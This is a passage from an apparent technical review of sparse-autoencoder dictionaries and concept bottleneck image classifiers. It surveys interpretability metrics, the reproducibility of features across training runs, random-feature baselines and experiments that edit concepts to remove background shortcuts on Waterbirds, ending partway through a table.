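Human labels exist for only a few datasets, so in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted an automatic test developed for language models. The test checks whether a description of a feature predicts the feature's activations on new images.

Their procedure divides each image into a grid of 16 patches, and the multimodal model LLaVA writes a caption for each patch. A language model reads the captions for five strongly activating images, together with the feature's activation on every patch, and describes what the feature responds to. It then reads the captions for ten other images, five strongly activating and five random, and uses its description to predict the feature's activation on each of their 160 patches. The autointerpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual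 activations. For one feature of a bird dictionary, the description was "green vegetation", with some detail about leaves and grass, and it scored 0.76.

Randomly shuffling the captions reduced the average score on one dictionary from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depend on the images' content. There is much less evidence from people. Sixteen participants did the same task for two features, branches and water. Across the 14 usable images, the model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.13 to 0.87. The model also predicted both features better than the average participant (0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water). A high score may therefore mean that a language model can predict the feature from captions, which isn't quite the same as a person understanding it.

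Chiaburu and colleagues computed this score and six standard metrics for 27 combinations of autoencoder, encoder and dataset. Only three pairs of metrics correlated strongly, all among measures of sparsity and dictionary structure, and two of those correlations had the opposite sign from the one they expected. The autointerpretability score didn't correlate strongly with any other metric, including monosemanticity. These examples show how far the two can diverge:

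| Autoencoder | Encoder and images | Monosemanticity | Autointerpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | ViT, birds | 0.106 (highest) | 0.16 |
| TopK | ViT, birds | 0.058 | 0.02 (lowest) |
| Matching pursuit | DINOv2, 100 ImageNet classes | 0.001 | 0.43 (highest) |

Whether autoencoders help can depend on which of the two scores is used. For DINOv2 embeddings of the birds, raw coordinates had higher monosemanticity than learned features (0.060 against 0.050) but lower autointerpretability (0.28 against 0.35).

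Some of this disagreement may come from how Chiaburu and colleagues calculate monosemanticity. Their formula divides the weighted similarities by the total number of image pairs, so a feature active on 10% of images can score at most about 0.01, however similar those images are. This penalizes the sparsest dictionaries, including the matching-pursuit dictionaries that did best on the other score. Dividing by the sum of the weights would avoid this penalty for rare features.

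Most of the tested dictionaries were also less sparse than usual. In the basic autoencoders, about half of the 12,288 features were active on each patch, and in the TopK autoencoders 20% were, far too many for a person to read as a short list of concepts. Only the matching-pursuit autoencoders, with at most 100 active features, were sparse in the usual sense. Averaged over the nine combinations of encoder and dataset, the matching-pursuit autoencoders scored 0.35, compared with 0.26 for the basic type and 0.08 for TopK. The warning against relying on a single metric seems justified, but the low average scores are weaker evidence about the sparser dictionaries that most classifiers use.

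### Are the wanted concepts in the dictionary?

Even a dictionary of well-named features may lack the concept a user needs. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) looked for missing concepts in a dictionary of 65,536 features, trained on CLIP activations for ImageNet. They named every feature with CLIP-Dissect and counted how many entries in a word list matched the name of at least one feature.

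| Word list | Entries | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| Broden (objects, parts, materials and other visual concepts) | 1,197 | 96% |
| VLG-CBM's concepts for ImageNet | 4,729 | 73% |
| DECIDER's concepts for ImageNet | 7,827 | 55% |
| Common English words, short list | 3,000 | 62% |
| Common English words, long list | 20,000 | 28% |

These percentages are only a rough guide to what the dictionary contains. Many common English words describe nothing visible, and near-synonyms compete for the same features, so a missing word doesn't always mean a missing concept. Poor matches can also inflate coverage, because every feature gets a name however badly it fits. The Broden list has about 55 features for each entry, which makes 96% coverage less impressive. The gaps in the two ImageNet lists are more informative, because the dictionary was trained on ImageNet and still left out 27% and 45% of the concepts.

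Kulkarni and colleagues also scored each feature for interpretability and steerability. Interpretability is the strength of the CLIP-Dissect match. Steerability measures whether turning the feature up makes a generative model produce what the name describes. To test steerability, they gave LLaVA a blank white image, set the feature to a fixed high value and asked for a one-word description. They then compared the answer with the feature's name. The next table divides the features at the average of each score.

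| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low interpretability | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| High interpretability | 19.9% | 18.8% |

Only 18.8% of the features are above average on both how well their names fit and how well they steer the model. The share would be 17.0% if the two properties were unrelated, so knowing that a feature has a fitting name barely helps predict whether it can steer the model. "Low" here means below average, and a large share of any dictionary's features would fall below the dictionary's own average. When Kulkarni and colleagues instead counted features as steerable if they beat the average raw CLIP unit, the share with both properties rose to 29.1%.

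Interpretability matters more than steerability for a classifier, because the head takes a feature's activation as input and never uses it to generate anything. On interpretability, 61% of the features are below average. A sparse head can give many of them zero weight, but its training does not favor features with names that describe them accurately.

The remedy, CB-SAE, combines a learned dictionary with a concept list. Kulkarni and colleagues keep the 30,000 features with the highest combined scores and delete the rest. They then add a smaller set of units (about 2,170 in their main experiment) for the concepts on the user's list that the remaining features don't cover. As in Label-free CBM, these units learn to reproduce CLIP's similarity scores, with the cubed cosine as the training objective. Their decoder vectors learn to restore what the deletion removed from the reconstruction. The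 method also feeds the reconstruction back through the new units, and an additional loss penalizes any failure to detect the same concepts again, so that changing a unit also changes what the reconstruction expresses.

| Group of units | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Original dictionary | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Deleted features | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Features kept | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| New concept units | 0.323 | 0.231 |
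| Complete CB-SAE | 0.244 | 0.261 |

Most of the improvement comes from deleting low-scoring features, which raises the average without changing any feature that remains. The new units score highest on interpretability, but CLIP supplied their training targets and a larger CLIP model graded them. The advantage held with graders from other families of image-text models, but those models may share some of CLIP's weaknesses.

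Kulkarni and colleagues tested CB-SAE on two versions of LLaVA and on UnCLIP, which generates images from CLIP embeddings. They didn't train a classifier head on it, so its effect on accuracy when each decision uses few concepts is unknown. The design would still be useful for classifiers, since it lets users request concepts that the dictionary missed. But it can only add concepts that CLIP already recognises, so if a doctor requested bone spurs, the new unit would imitate how CLIP identifies them.

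### How good are labels made by models?

The same dependence affects every method that uses a model for labelling. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested Label-free CBM, LaBo and VLG-CBM on three datasets with expert concept labels. They gave all three methods the experts' list of concepts, so errors couldn't come from a badly chosen list. They had to leave out DN-CBM because it doesn't accept a list chosen in advance.

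Concept accuracy was measured as the probability that a concept's value is higher for a random image with the concept than for a random one without it. This measure works for rare concepts, where a model could get a high percentage of answers right by always answering "absent".

Concept values can pass this test and still carry extra information about the class. To detect such leakage, Debole and colleagues rank the $k$ concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, starting with the weakest. For each $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, they train one classifier on the true labels of the first $\ell$ concepts and another on the predicted values. If $g_\ell$ is the amount by which the second classifier's F1 exceeds the first's, then

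$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(g_\ell, 0),$$

where $Z$ is one minus the average F1 on the true labels. For example, suppose the true labels of one, two and three concepts give F1 scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the predicted values give 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. The gaps are 0.3, 0.2 and 0, $Z$ is one third, and the leakage is 0.5. The predicted values do better with only the weakest concepts, so they must contain something that those concepts don't describe.

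Debole and colleagues also measured disentanglement, which is high when each predicted value is informative about only one true concept. In photographs of faces, the predicted value for "bangs" might also help predict hair colour. If these were the only two concepts, the value's disentanglement would be 0 if it were equally useful for predicting both, and 0.53 if 90% of its usefulness were for predicting bangs.

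The labels from foundation models sometimes differed considerably from the experts' labels, depending on the task. The classifiers often still predicted the right class from poor concepts, and class accuracy was not strongly related to concept quality. Debole and colleagues conclude that replacing human labels can substantially reduce interpretability. Their test of the labelling is fair because it uses the experts' vocabulary. That vocabulary may put CLIP at a disadvantage, though, since CLIP handles the language of web captions better than specialist terms.

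Concepts that a method generates itself are harder to check because no expert labels exist for them. For Mechanistic CBM, De Santis and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label both the training and test images. Any score for the concept layer on the test images therefore measures how consistently the layer reproduces GPT-4.1's judgements, whether or not those judgements are correct.

Random labelling mistakes lower such a score because no layer can predict them, but systematic mistakes don't lower it. If GPT-4.1 marked "wet fur" on every otter, including dry ones, a layer that had only learned to recognise otters would get a perfect score for wet fur.

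## Would a different dictionary give different variables?

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights. If a second run starts from different weights and learns different features, the classifier gets different inputs, and its explanation of the same photograph changes even if its prediction doesn't.

The invented zebra photograph from earlier has the embedding $(0.5, 0.7, 0.1, 0.5)$, and the zebra probe has the weights $(1, 2, -1, 0.5)$. Suppose two training runs each learn two features, and the rewritten probe is the head.

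| Run | Feature | Direction | Activation | Head weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | striped | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | horse | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.70 | 2.0 | 1.40 |
| 2 | zebra | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 0.86 | 2.2 | 1.89 |
| 2 | plain-coated horse | (−0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.01 |

Both runs give the photograph a zebra score of 1.90. The first explains the score by a horse's shape and stripes. The second explains it only by the photograph's resemblance to a zebra, which is circular. The two dictionaries span the same plane, so they reconstruct the embedding equally well, and a researcher can't use accuracy to choose between them.

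### How many features come back

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how often autoencoders learn different features when only their random starting weights differ. They trained the autoencoders on language model activations, using the same text in the same order.

Features have no fixed order, so comparing two dictionaries requires matching their features first. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs features one-to-one across the dictionaries to maximize the average cosine similarity of the pairs. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. A feature counts as shared if both runs of the algorithm pair it with the same feature and both similarities are at least 0.7. In the zebra example, the algorithm pairs "striped" with "zebra" and "horse" with "plain-coated horse".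 Both pairs have a similarity of 0.6, so the two dictionaries count as sharing no features.

Two dictionaries of 32,768 features trained on a small model, Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,072 features, the overlap was 30%. Across nine dictionaries trained on Pythia, about 35% of an average dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap shrank as dictionaries grew and as more features were active at once, and it rose with longer training.

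DN-CBM's dictionary may show more overlap than these numbers suggest, because it uses a basic autoencoder, and Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for that type than for TopK. Earlier studies of smaller basic dictionaries had reported over 90% overlap.

Many features that don't recur across runs are easy to interpret. One run on Pythia had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the feature's description predicted its activations well (a score of 0.865 out of 1). The feature matched to it in the other run responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second dictionary would have had no sign that the first feature was available.

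Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that are stable between runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. An unstable feature has little effect on its own and usually responds to a rare surface detail of the text. The unstable features also lie together in low-dimensional subspaces that do recur, much as both zebra dictionaries span one plane. The researchers pooled features from several runs to build more stable dictionaries that explained as much variance.

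This should keep a classifier's accuracy fairly stable across runs. It helps less with explanations, because a reader sees individual features, not the subspace they share. A feature with little effect on average could also be decisive for one class, such as a rare bird with an unusual crest.

Rare features can be unreliable even within one dictionary. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased texts and checked which features of TopK autoencoders stayed active. Features active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs stayed active 64.5% of the time when $k$, the number of features the autoencoder keeps, was 32, but only 49.7% of the time when it was 128. Dictionary width made hardly any difference. With a larger $k$, many features lie just above the cutoff, and a small change in the input lets other features displace them. This experiment used only language models.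 A similar test for images could compare two photographs of the same animal.

### Does more data help?

If different runs find different features because they were trained on too little data, the easy remedy is to train on more. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* by comparing dictionaries trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens (word pieces). For the language model Gemma-2-2B, the table gives the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's criterion.

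| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

More training data makes features more reproducible, even after reconstruction has nearly stopped improving. With 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already very close to the reference, but five out of six BatchTopK features had no close counterpart in it. A researcher who stops training once reconstruction looks good may therefore stop too early to get reproducible features.

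These percentages probably overstate the agreement between independent runs. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the matched features have the same position in both dictionaries, which is very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights. The comparison also doesn't show whether two runs on 500 million tokens would agree.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features converge as data grows, but only under strong conditions. Training has to find the best possible dictionary, and that dictionary has to be unique apart from the order of its features. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to a failure of the first condition, because a run can get stuck in one of the training loss's many local optima, which more data doesn't remove.

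Image dictionaries are often trained on much less data. DN-CBM used about three million image embeddings, fewer than the smallest sample in the table. A whole-image embedding isn't equivalent to a token, so the percentages don't apply directly, but there is little reason to assume that three million is enough.

### Splitting, absorption and the size of the dictionary

The variables also depend on how many features the researcher chooses to learn. In one language model, a small dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing files as strings of letters and digits. A larger dictionary replaced it with three features, for letters, digits and encoded text. This is called feature splitting. The split does no harm if a reader recognises the three as parts of one concept, but a sparse head now needs three weights to use base64 text as evidence.

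Absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when, for example, the "striped" feature is off for zebras because a "zebra" feature is active instead. Paulo and Belrose cite a dictionary with one feature for words starting with L and another for the word "lion". The general feature can stay off for "lion", so its name is right about most words but wrong about an exception that readers wouldn't expect.

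In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that no dictionary size eliminates these problems by giving a complete set of basic units. They trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features on the language model GPT-2 Small and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some additions lowered the reconstruction error, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others raised it because they duplicated information the smaller dictionary already represented.

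Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but large ones tend to merge concepts. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with objects in three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can learn six features, one per colour and one per shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger one can learn a feature for each of the nine combinations and represent the blue square with just one. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length one, each with an activation of 1, the penalty on activations is 2 for the pair and about 1.41 for a single "blue square" feature. Training therefore favours the combined feature, although it adds no information.

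In practice, the variables do seem to depend on the dictionary. When Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder vectors of the first, a feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping whichever suits the task.

Dictionary size also affects how short a classifier's explanation looks. A class of blue objects needs one weight with the six-feature dictionary and three with the nine-feature one, but a class of blue squares needs two with the six-feature dictionary and one with the nine-feature one. A comparison at five effective concepts per class therefore partly reflects how specific each dictionary's features are.

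### Tying the dictionary to the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) studied stability in vision models in *Archetypal SAE*. To improve it, they proposed an archetypal autoencoder, in which each decoder vector must be a weighted average of real data points, with no negative weights, rather than being free to point in any direction.

Averaging over every image patch in ImageNet would be too expensive, so Fel and colleagues first group the patches into 32,000 clusters and use the cluster centres. With the centres as the rows of $C$, the dictionary is

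$$D = WC + \Lambda,$$

where each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that add up to one. The matrix $\Lambda$ allows small deviations from the averages, and the version that includes it is called relaxed.

Stability here is the average cosine similarity between dictionaries from different runs, after the Hungarian algorithm matches their features. The table shows results for 2,000 features of DINOv2.

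| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| JumpReLU | 89.9% | 0.539 |
| Basic (ReLU with penalty) | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| Convex matrix factorisation | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal, on top of TopK | 89.3% | 0.927 |

So the instability is not limited to language models, and as in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, the basic type is more stable than TopK. In one comparison, the second most important feature for the class "rabbit" had no real counterpart in another run, as its partner there had a similarity of only 0.58. Fel and colleagues suggest that a stability near 0.5 roughly means that half the concepts return and half are new. It could also mean that every feature returns noticeably altered; the two zebra dictionaries, for example, have a stability of 0.6 but share no features.

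The relaxed archetypal dictionary is much more stable and reconstructs its inputs almost as well, but two details of the method probably exaggerate its stability. In the published pseudocode, every decoder vector starts at a cluster centre with no randomness, so runs that share cluster centres also start from the same dictionary. The dictionary's vectors also resemble one another more than TopK's do. A measure of how many directions dominate the dictionary is 5.9, compared with 141.6 for TopK. When all features are somewhat alike, even a bad match has a fairly high similarity.

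A stable method can still find the wrong variables, because it can make the same mistake every time. Fel and colleagues tested for this by making collages of four objects, such as different gems, and checking whether each kind of object got its own feature. On DINOv2, the best single feature detected an object's presence with 94% accuracy for the relaxed archetypal dictionary and 81% for TopK. With four different objects drawn from 9 to 20 kinds, always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time, so TopK had learned little about the individual objects. This result is better evidence for the archetypal method than its stability is, although the researchers set the number of features to the number of objects, which nobody knows for ordinary photographs.

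### How well random features do

A tougher comparison tests how much of a dictionary's performance depends on training. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept part of an autoencoder random and trained the rest. One version freezes the decoder vectors at random directions, and another freezes the encoder's. A "soft-frozen" version trains the decoder vectors but keeps each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

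The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B. The probing columns show how accurately a linear classifier recognises a concept, such as a person's profession, from the one or five most useful features. The five-feature classifier is close to the sparse heads used on images. Causal editing measures whether changing features alters one fact in the model's output without altering others.

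| Version | Variance explained | Probing, 1 feature | Probing, 5 features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on the probing tasks, so five features from the frozen decoder achieve about three quarters of the trained dictionary's advantage over chance. Drawing the random directions to match the spread of the real activations raises the five-feature score to 0.797. Random directions score this well partly because the dictionary has 73,728 features, and a few will fit almost any concept by luck.

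Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their baselines "match" trained autoencoders. The fully frozen versions explain far less variance and are worse at causal editing. The soft-frozen decoder comes much closer, but it is less random than it sounds. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point, and in a space of 2,304 dimensions nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to a random vector. Training can therefore still change each feature substantially.

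Their tests on artificial data are more worrying. They generated vectors from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare, and trained dictionaries of exactly that size. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while TopK recovered 43%. The recovered features were mainly the most common ones, so the missing features could be the ones that matter for classifying rare species.

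For images, Korznikov and colleagues give examples but no scores. They show pictures that activate features of trained autoencoders and of autoencoders with random weights, on four layers of CLIP. Some trained features on two of the layers look clearer, while many on the other two are ambiguous. Klotz and colleagues' finding that trained dictionaries match human labels clearly better than untrained ones is therefore stronger evidence about images.

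The tests are also noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined the standard test suite for language-model autoencoders. Two of its tests, which remove features and measure the effect on a classifier, can give lower scores the longer an autoencoder trains. The most reliable test is a version of probing with 113 datasets, but even it does not reliably separate similar autoencoders. When Chanin compared four variants with three training runs each, a different variant scored highest in each run on many of the tests.

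Repeating the ordinary probing test on one autoencoder showed that scores from two single runs have to differ by about 0.035 with one feature, or 0.012 with five, for the difference to be meaningful. By that standard, the best frozen decoder's gap of 0.029 with one feature could be noise, but its gap of 0.052 with five features is real. Training produces better inputs for a short classifier, but by less than the readable feature names might suggest.

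### Are single neurons good enough?

A researcher could avoid choosing a dictionary by using the encoder's own neurons, which are the same for everyone who downloads the model. The usual objection is that a neuron mixes unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay on image and language models.

The image example comes from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. One of its neurons responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers long cited it as proof that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped contour. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that V-shaped flames activate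 it and rounded shapes reduce its activation. Cammarata thinks such neurons start with one pattern and pick up related ones during training.

The percentages and the evidence for neurons from Arora and colleagues come only from language models. Cammarata judged that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, whereas an automated project in 2023 had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons. In Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90% of neurons, roughly, have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are unexplained. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

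Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look mixed. "Pointed contour" may describe everything the neuron responds to, but it explains why a classifier labeled a photograph as a car less well than "car front" would. A learned dictionary might separate car fronts from cat faces, which would be more useful for explaining classifications even if the neuron has a single meaning.

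Some earlier results on images allow a rough comparison. The final embedding of an ordinary ResNet-50 consists of averaged outputs of neurons that each have their own ReLU, unlike the arbitrary coordinates of CLIP's final embedding. In tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, these ResNet units were slightly better inputs for a sparse ImageNet head than named concepts, but their automatic names fitted somewhat less well. The naming tool predated the multimodal models that now name features. With names from a current model, the ResNet's own units would be a serious alternative to a learned dictionary.

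Neurons solve the reproducibility problem only while the encoder stays the same. A hospital that replaces its encoder gets new neurons, just as it would need a new dictionary. CLIP users would also have to take neurons from inside the network, where each layer has thousands and every image patch has its own activations. A sparse head would still have to select the few that matter.

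## Can people correct a classifier by editing its concepts?

If a classifier relies on a concept, deleting that concept should change the decisions that depend on it and leave the others unchanged. High accuracy doesn't show this, since a head can be accurate even with meaningless inputs. Editing is also one of the main practical reasons to want named inputs. Someone who notices that a bird classifier relies on the background could delete the background concepts and keep the rest.

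In a linear head, deleting concept $j$ reduces the lead of class $c$ over class $c'$ by

$$(w_{cj}-w_{c'j})\,a_j,$$

where $a_j$ is the concept's value and $w_{cj}$ its weight for class $c$. The decision flips if this amount exceeds the lead. Nothing changes for an image on which the concept's value is zero.

The next table uses invented numbers. A positive score means "waterbird" and a negative score means "landbird". The weights are 2 for "gull", 1.5 for "beach", −2 for "sparrow" and −1.5 for "forest".

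| Photograph | Gull | Beach | Sparrow | Forest | Score | Score without "beach" and "forest" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull on a beach | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 2.95 | 1.60 |
| Gull in a forest | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.40 | 0.80 |
| Sparrow on a beach | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.15 | −0.20 |
| Distant sparrow on a beach | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.75 | 0.40 |

The edit corrects the classifications of the second and third photographs but not the fourth. In the fourth, the "gull" feature is active even though there is no gull, because the encoder associates gulls with beaches, and deleting "beach" from the head doesn't remove that association.

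### Removing the background from a bird classifier

Rao and colleagues ran this kind of test on DN-CBM with Waterbirds-100, a dataset with two classes, landbirds and waterbirds. In the training images, every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water, so a classifier could classify them all correctly from the background alone. The test images also include landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

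They fitted a head to the features of CLIP's ResNet-50 with a strong penalty on the weights, then kept only the five largest weights for each class. They sorted the ten remaining concepts by hand, going by their names:

| Class | Bird concepts | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | sparrow, parrot, crow | forest, clic |
| Waterbird | gull, ducks | landing, beach, canoeing |

They then measured accuracy with only the bird concepts and with only the others.

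| Test images | All ten concepts | Only bird concepts | No bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |
| Landbirds on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |

Keeping only the bird concepts improved accuracy when the background was misleading and lowered it by less than two points when it wasn't. With only the other five concepts, the classifier got fewer than 30% of the birds on unfamiliar backgrounds right, far worse than guessing, so those concepts mostly carry information about the background. The concept names were accurate enough to separate the two kinds of evidence, even though one of them, "clic", means nothing to a reader.

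The edit only partly removed the influence of the background. Accuracy on waterbirds was still 20 points higher on water than on land, down from 36. Some of the remaining gap may come from "gull" and "ducks" responding to water, as in the invented example. Birds may also be harder to see against some backgrounds.

Editing was easy in this experiment because the researchers knew in advance that the background was the shortcut and had only ten names to sort. They didn't report what happens after deleting five concepts at random, which would show how much of the gain depends on the names. On ImageNet, where Mechanistic CBM uses more than 2,500 concepts, an editor would first have to find the shortcut.

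### When deleting concepts backfires

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) reports a similar edit that failed badly. Six people removed the concepts they considered spurious from a Post-hoc CBM built on CLIP ViT-L/14. In a second experiment, a language model chose what to remove. The table shows accuracy on the group of images that the classifier handled worst. MetaShift is another dataset with a known shortcut.

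| Classifier | Waterbirds, people | Waterbirds, language model | MetaShift, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Concepts removed | 13.9% | 2.5% | 73.9% |
| Removed, head retrained | 33.2% | 38.0% | 84.4% |
| Removed, head retrained on reweighted images | 55.6% | 61.9% | 87.3% |

Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the classifier had only 10 to 30 concepts and had relied on the shortcut instead of the useful ones. This may be part of the reason, but DN-CBM's head improved with only ten concepts. It had started out less dependent on the background, with 57.5% accuracy on its worst group.

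Whether concept values are usually zero probably matters too. A sparse autoencoder's feature is zero on most images, so deleting it doesn't change their scores. A Post-hoc CBM's concept value is almost never exactly zero, so deleting a concept can shift the scores of every image. The other weights and the constant were fitted with that concept present and aren't adjusted after the deletion, so the shift could push most images into one class. The results fit this explanation. After removal, average accuracy on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of about 19 points across runs, and on a dataset of faces it fell from 76.2% to 19.9%.

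Retraining the head restores the balance, but the head can relearn the shortcut through other concepts. In one classifier, "forest" and "tree" were among the top five concepts for landbirds. After they were removed and the head was retrained as usual, "bamboo" appeared in the top five, because recognising land still helped the head classify the training images.

The more successful version changes how much each training image counts. It takes the values $v_i$ of the removed concepts for each image and trains a small classifier to tell real pairs of $v_i$ and class $y_i$ from pairs with shuffled classes. If $\eta_i$ is the estimated probability that a pair is shuffled, the image gets the weight

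$$u_i = \frac{\eta_i}{1-\eta_i}.$$

Suppose half the birds are waterbirds, and 95% of each kind appear on their usual background. Waterbirds on water make up 47.5% of the real pairs and 25% of the shuffled ones, so each gets a weight of about 0.53. Waterbirds on land make up only 2.5% of the real pairs but also 25% of the shuffled ones, so each gets a weight of 10. The head then gains little by recognising the background. The full method, CBDebug, also blends pictures of the unwanted concepts into some training images. It scored slightly lower than reweighting alone on Waterbirds but higher on MetaShift.

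This remedy uses the concepts to find the images that need more weight, so the concepts are useful even when deleting them isn't enough. But the remedy only works if the training set contains some counterexamples, and the one used by Rao and colleagues had no waterbirds on land.

Deleting features inside the encoder has had mixed results. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) tested three autoencoder settings at each of CLIP's twelve layers. The best combination raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 22.4% to 36.6%, while removing random features had almost no effect. Targeted removal brought no improvement in 20 of the 36 combinations, so the best result is partly due to selecting the highest of 36 scores.

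Some encoders may not need this correction. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) dropped a Waterbirds test from its benchmark because classifiers on DINOv2, SigLIP and an ordinary vision transformer didn't seem to pick up the shortcut.

### Correcting a single photograph

A person can change a concept's value for one image instead of deleting the concept everywhere. De Santis and colleagues show a skin lesion that Mechanistic CBM misclassified as basal cell carcinoma, mainly because it detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" that weren't there. Setting this concept to zero corrected the prediction.

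The example shows that the explanation identified an input that affected the decision, but not that the input was named correctly. Zeroing any input that contributes enough to the wrong class will change the decision, whatever the input is called. A doctor using the classifier would also have to notice, without being told the diagnosis, that the nests are absent.

A controlled test should therefore compare informed edits with random ones. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) took misclassified images and gradually lowered the value of a concept that contributed strongly but was absent according to the labels. Its classifier arranges concepts in a hierarchy and passes each edit on to related, narrower concepts. The edits corrected 19% more images than the same procedure did with Label-free CBM. Lowering random concepts barely changed the classifier's confidence.

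*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest numbers on the side effects of editing concepts. Its classifier, MM-CBM, computes concept values for both the image and the class name, multiplies them, and adds up the five largest products. The edit raised the image's value for every concept labelled as present.

| Measure | ImageNet | 200 birds |
|---|---|---|
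| Accuracy before | 81.74% | 76.46% |
| Accuracy after | 87.06% | 83.16% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 41.08% | 60.67% |
| Right answers changed | 2.67% | 9.92% |
| Accuracy after editing shuffled concepts | 81.08% | 53.54% |

The edits corrected far more predictions than they broke, and the shuffled control shows that it matters which concepts are raised. But the concept labels reveal much about the correct class because, as in VLG-CBM, an object detector searched each image only for concepts on its true class's list. Raising the detected concepts therefore pushes the score towards that class.

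Another experiment in the paper suggests how large this effect is. Deleting every concept that wasn't on the true class's list raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.91% to 86.46%, nearly as much as the edit did, without using any information about which concepts were visible. Shi and colleagues present this deletion as a diagnostic, not as a way to classify images.

A person who marked every visible concept would probably correct fewer errors than the table suggests, because they would also raise concepts that count towards other classes. In a human check of 453 image–concept pairs, 72.9% of the strongly active concepts outside the true class's list were present in the image.

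### Adjusting the weights

Changing a concept's weight affects every image on which the concept is active, so correcting one error can also fix similar errors or cause new ones. Schrodi and colleagues had GPT-4o propose weight changes for an ImageNet version of their classifier, whose concepts come from matrix factorisation. For each error, they gave GPT-4o the image, the top five concepts and their contributions to the predicted and the correct class. They asked it to fix the error without affecting other images.

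Some of the first suggestions were too strong and caused errors on images that the classifier had previously got right. The researchers therefore searched the training set for a factor between 0 and 1 by which to shrink each change. All three edits they show corrected the chosen image:

| Predicted before | Predicted after | Test accuracy before | Test accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| volcano | loggerhead sea turtle | 79.322% | 79.322% |
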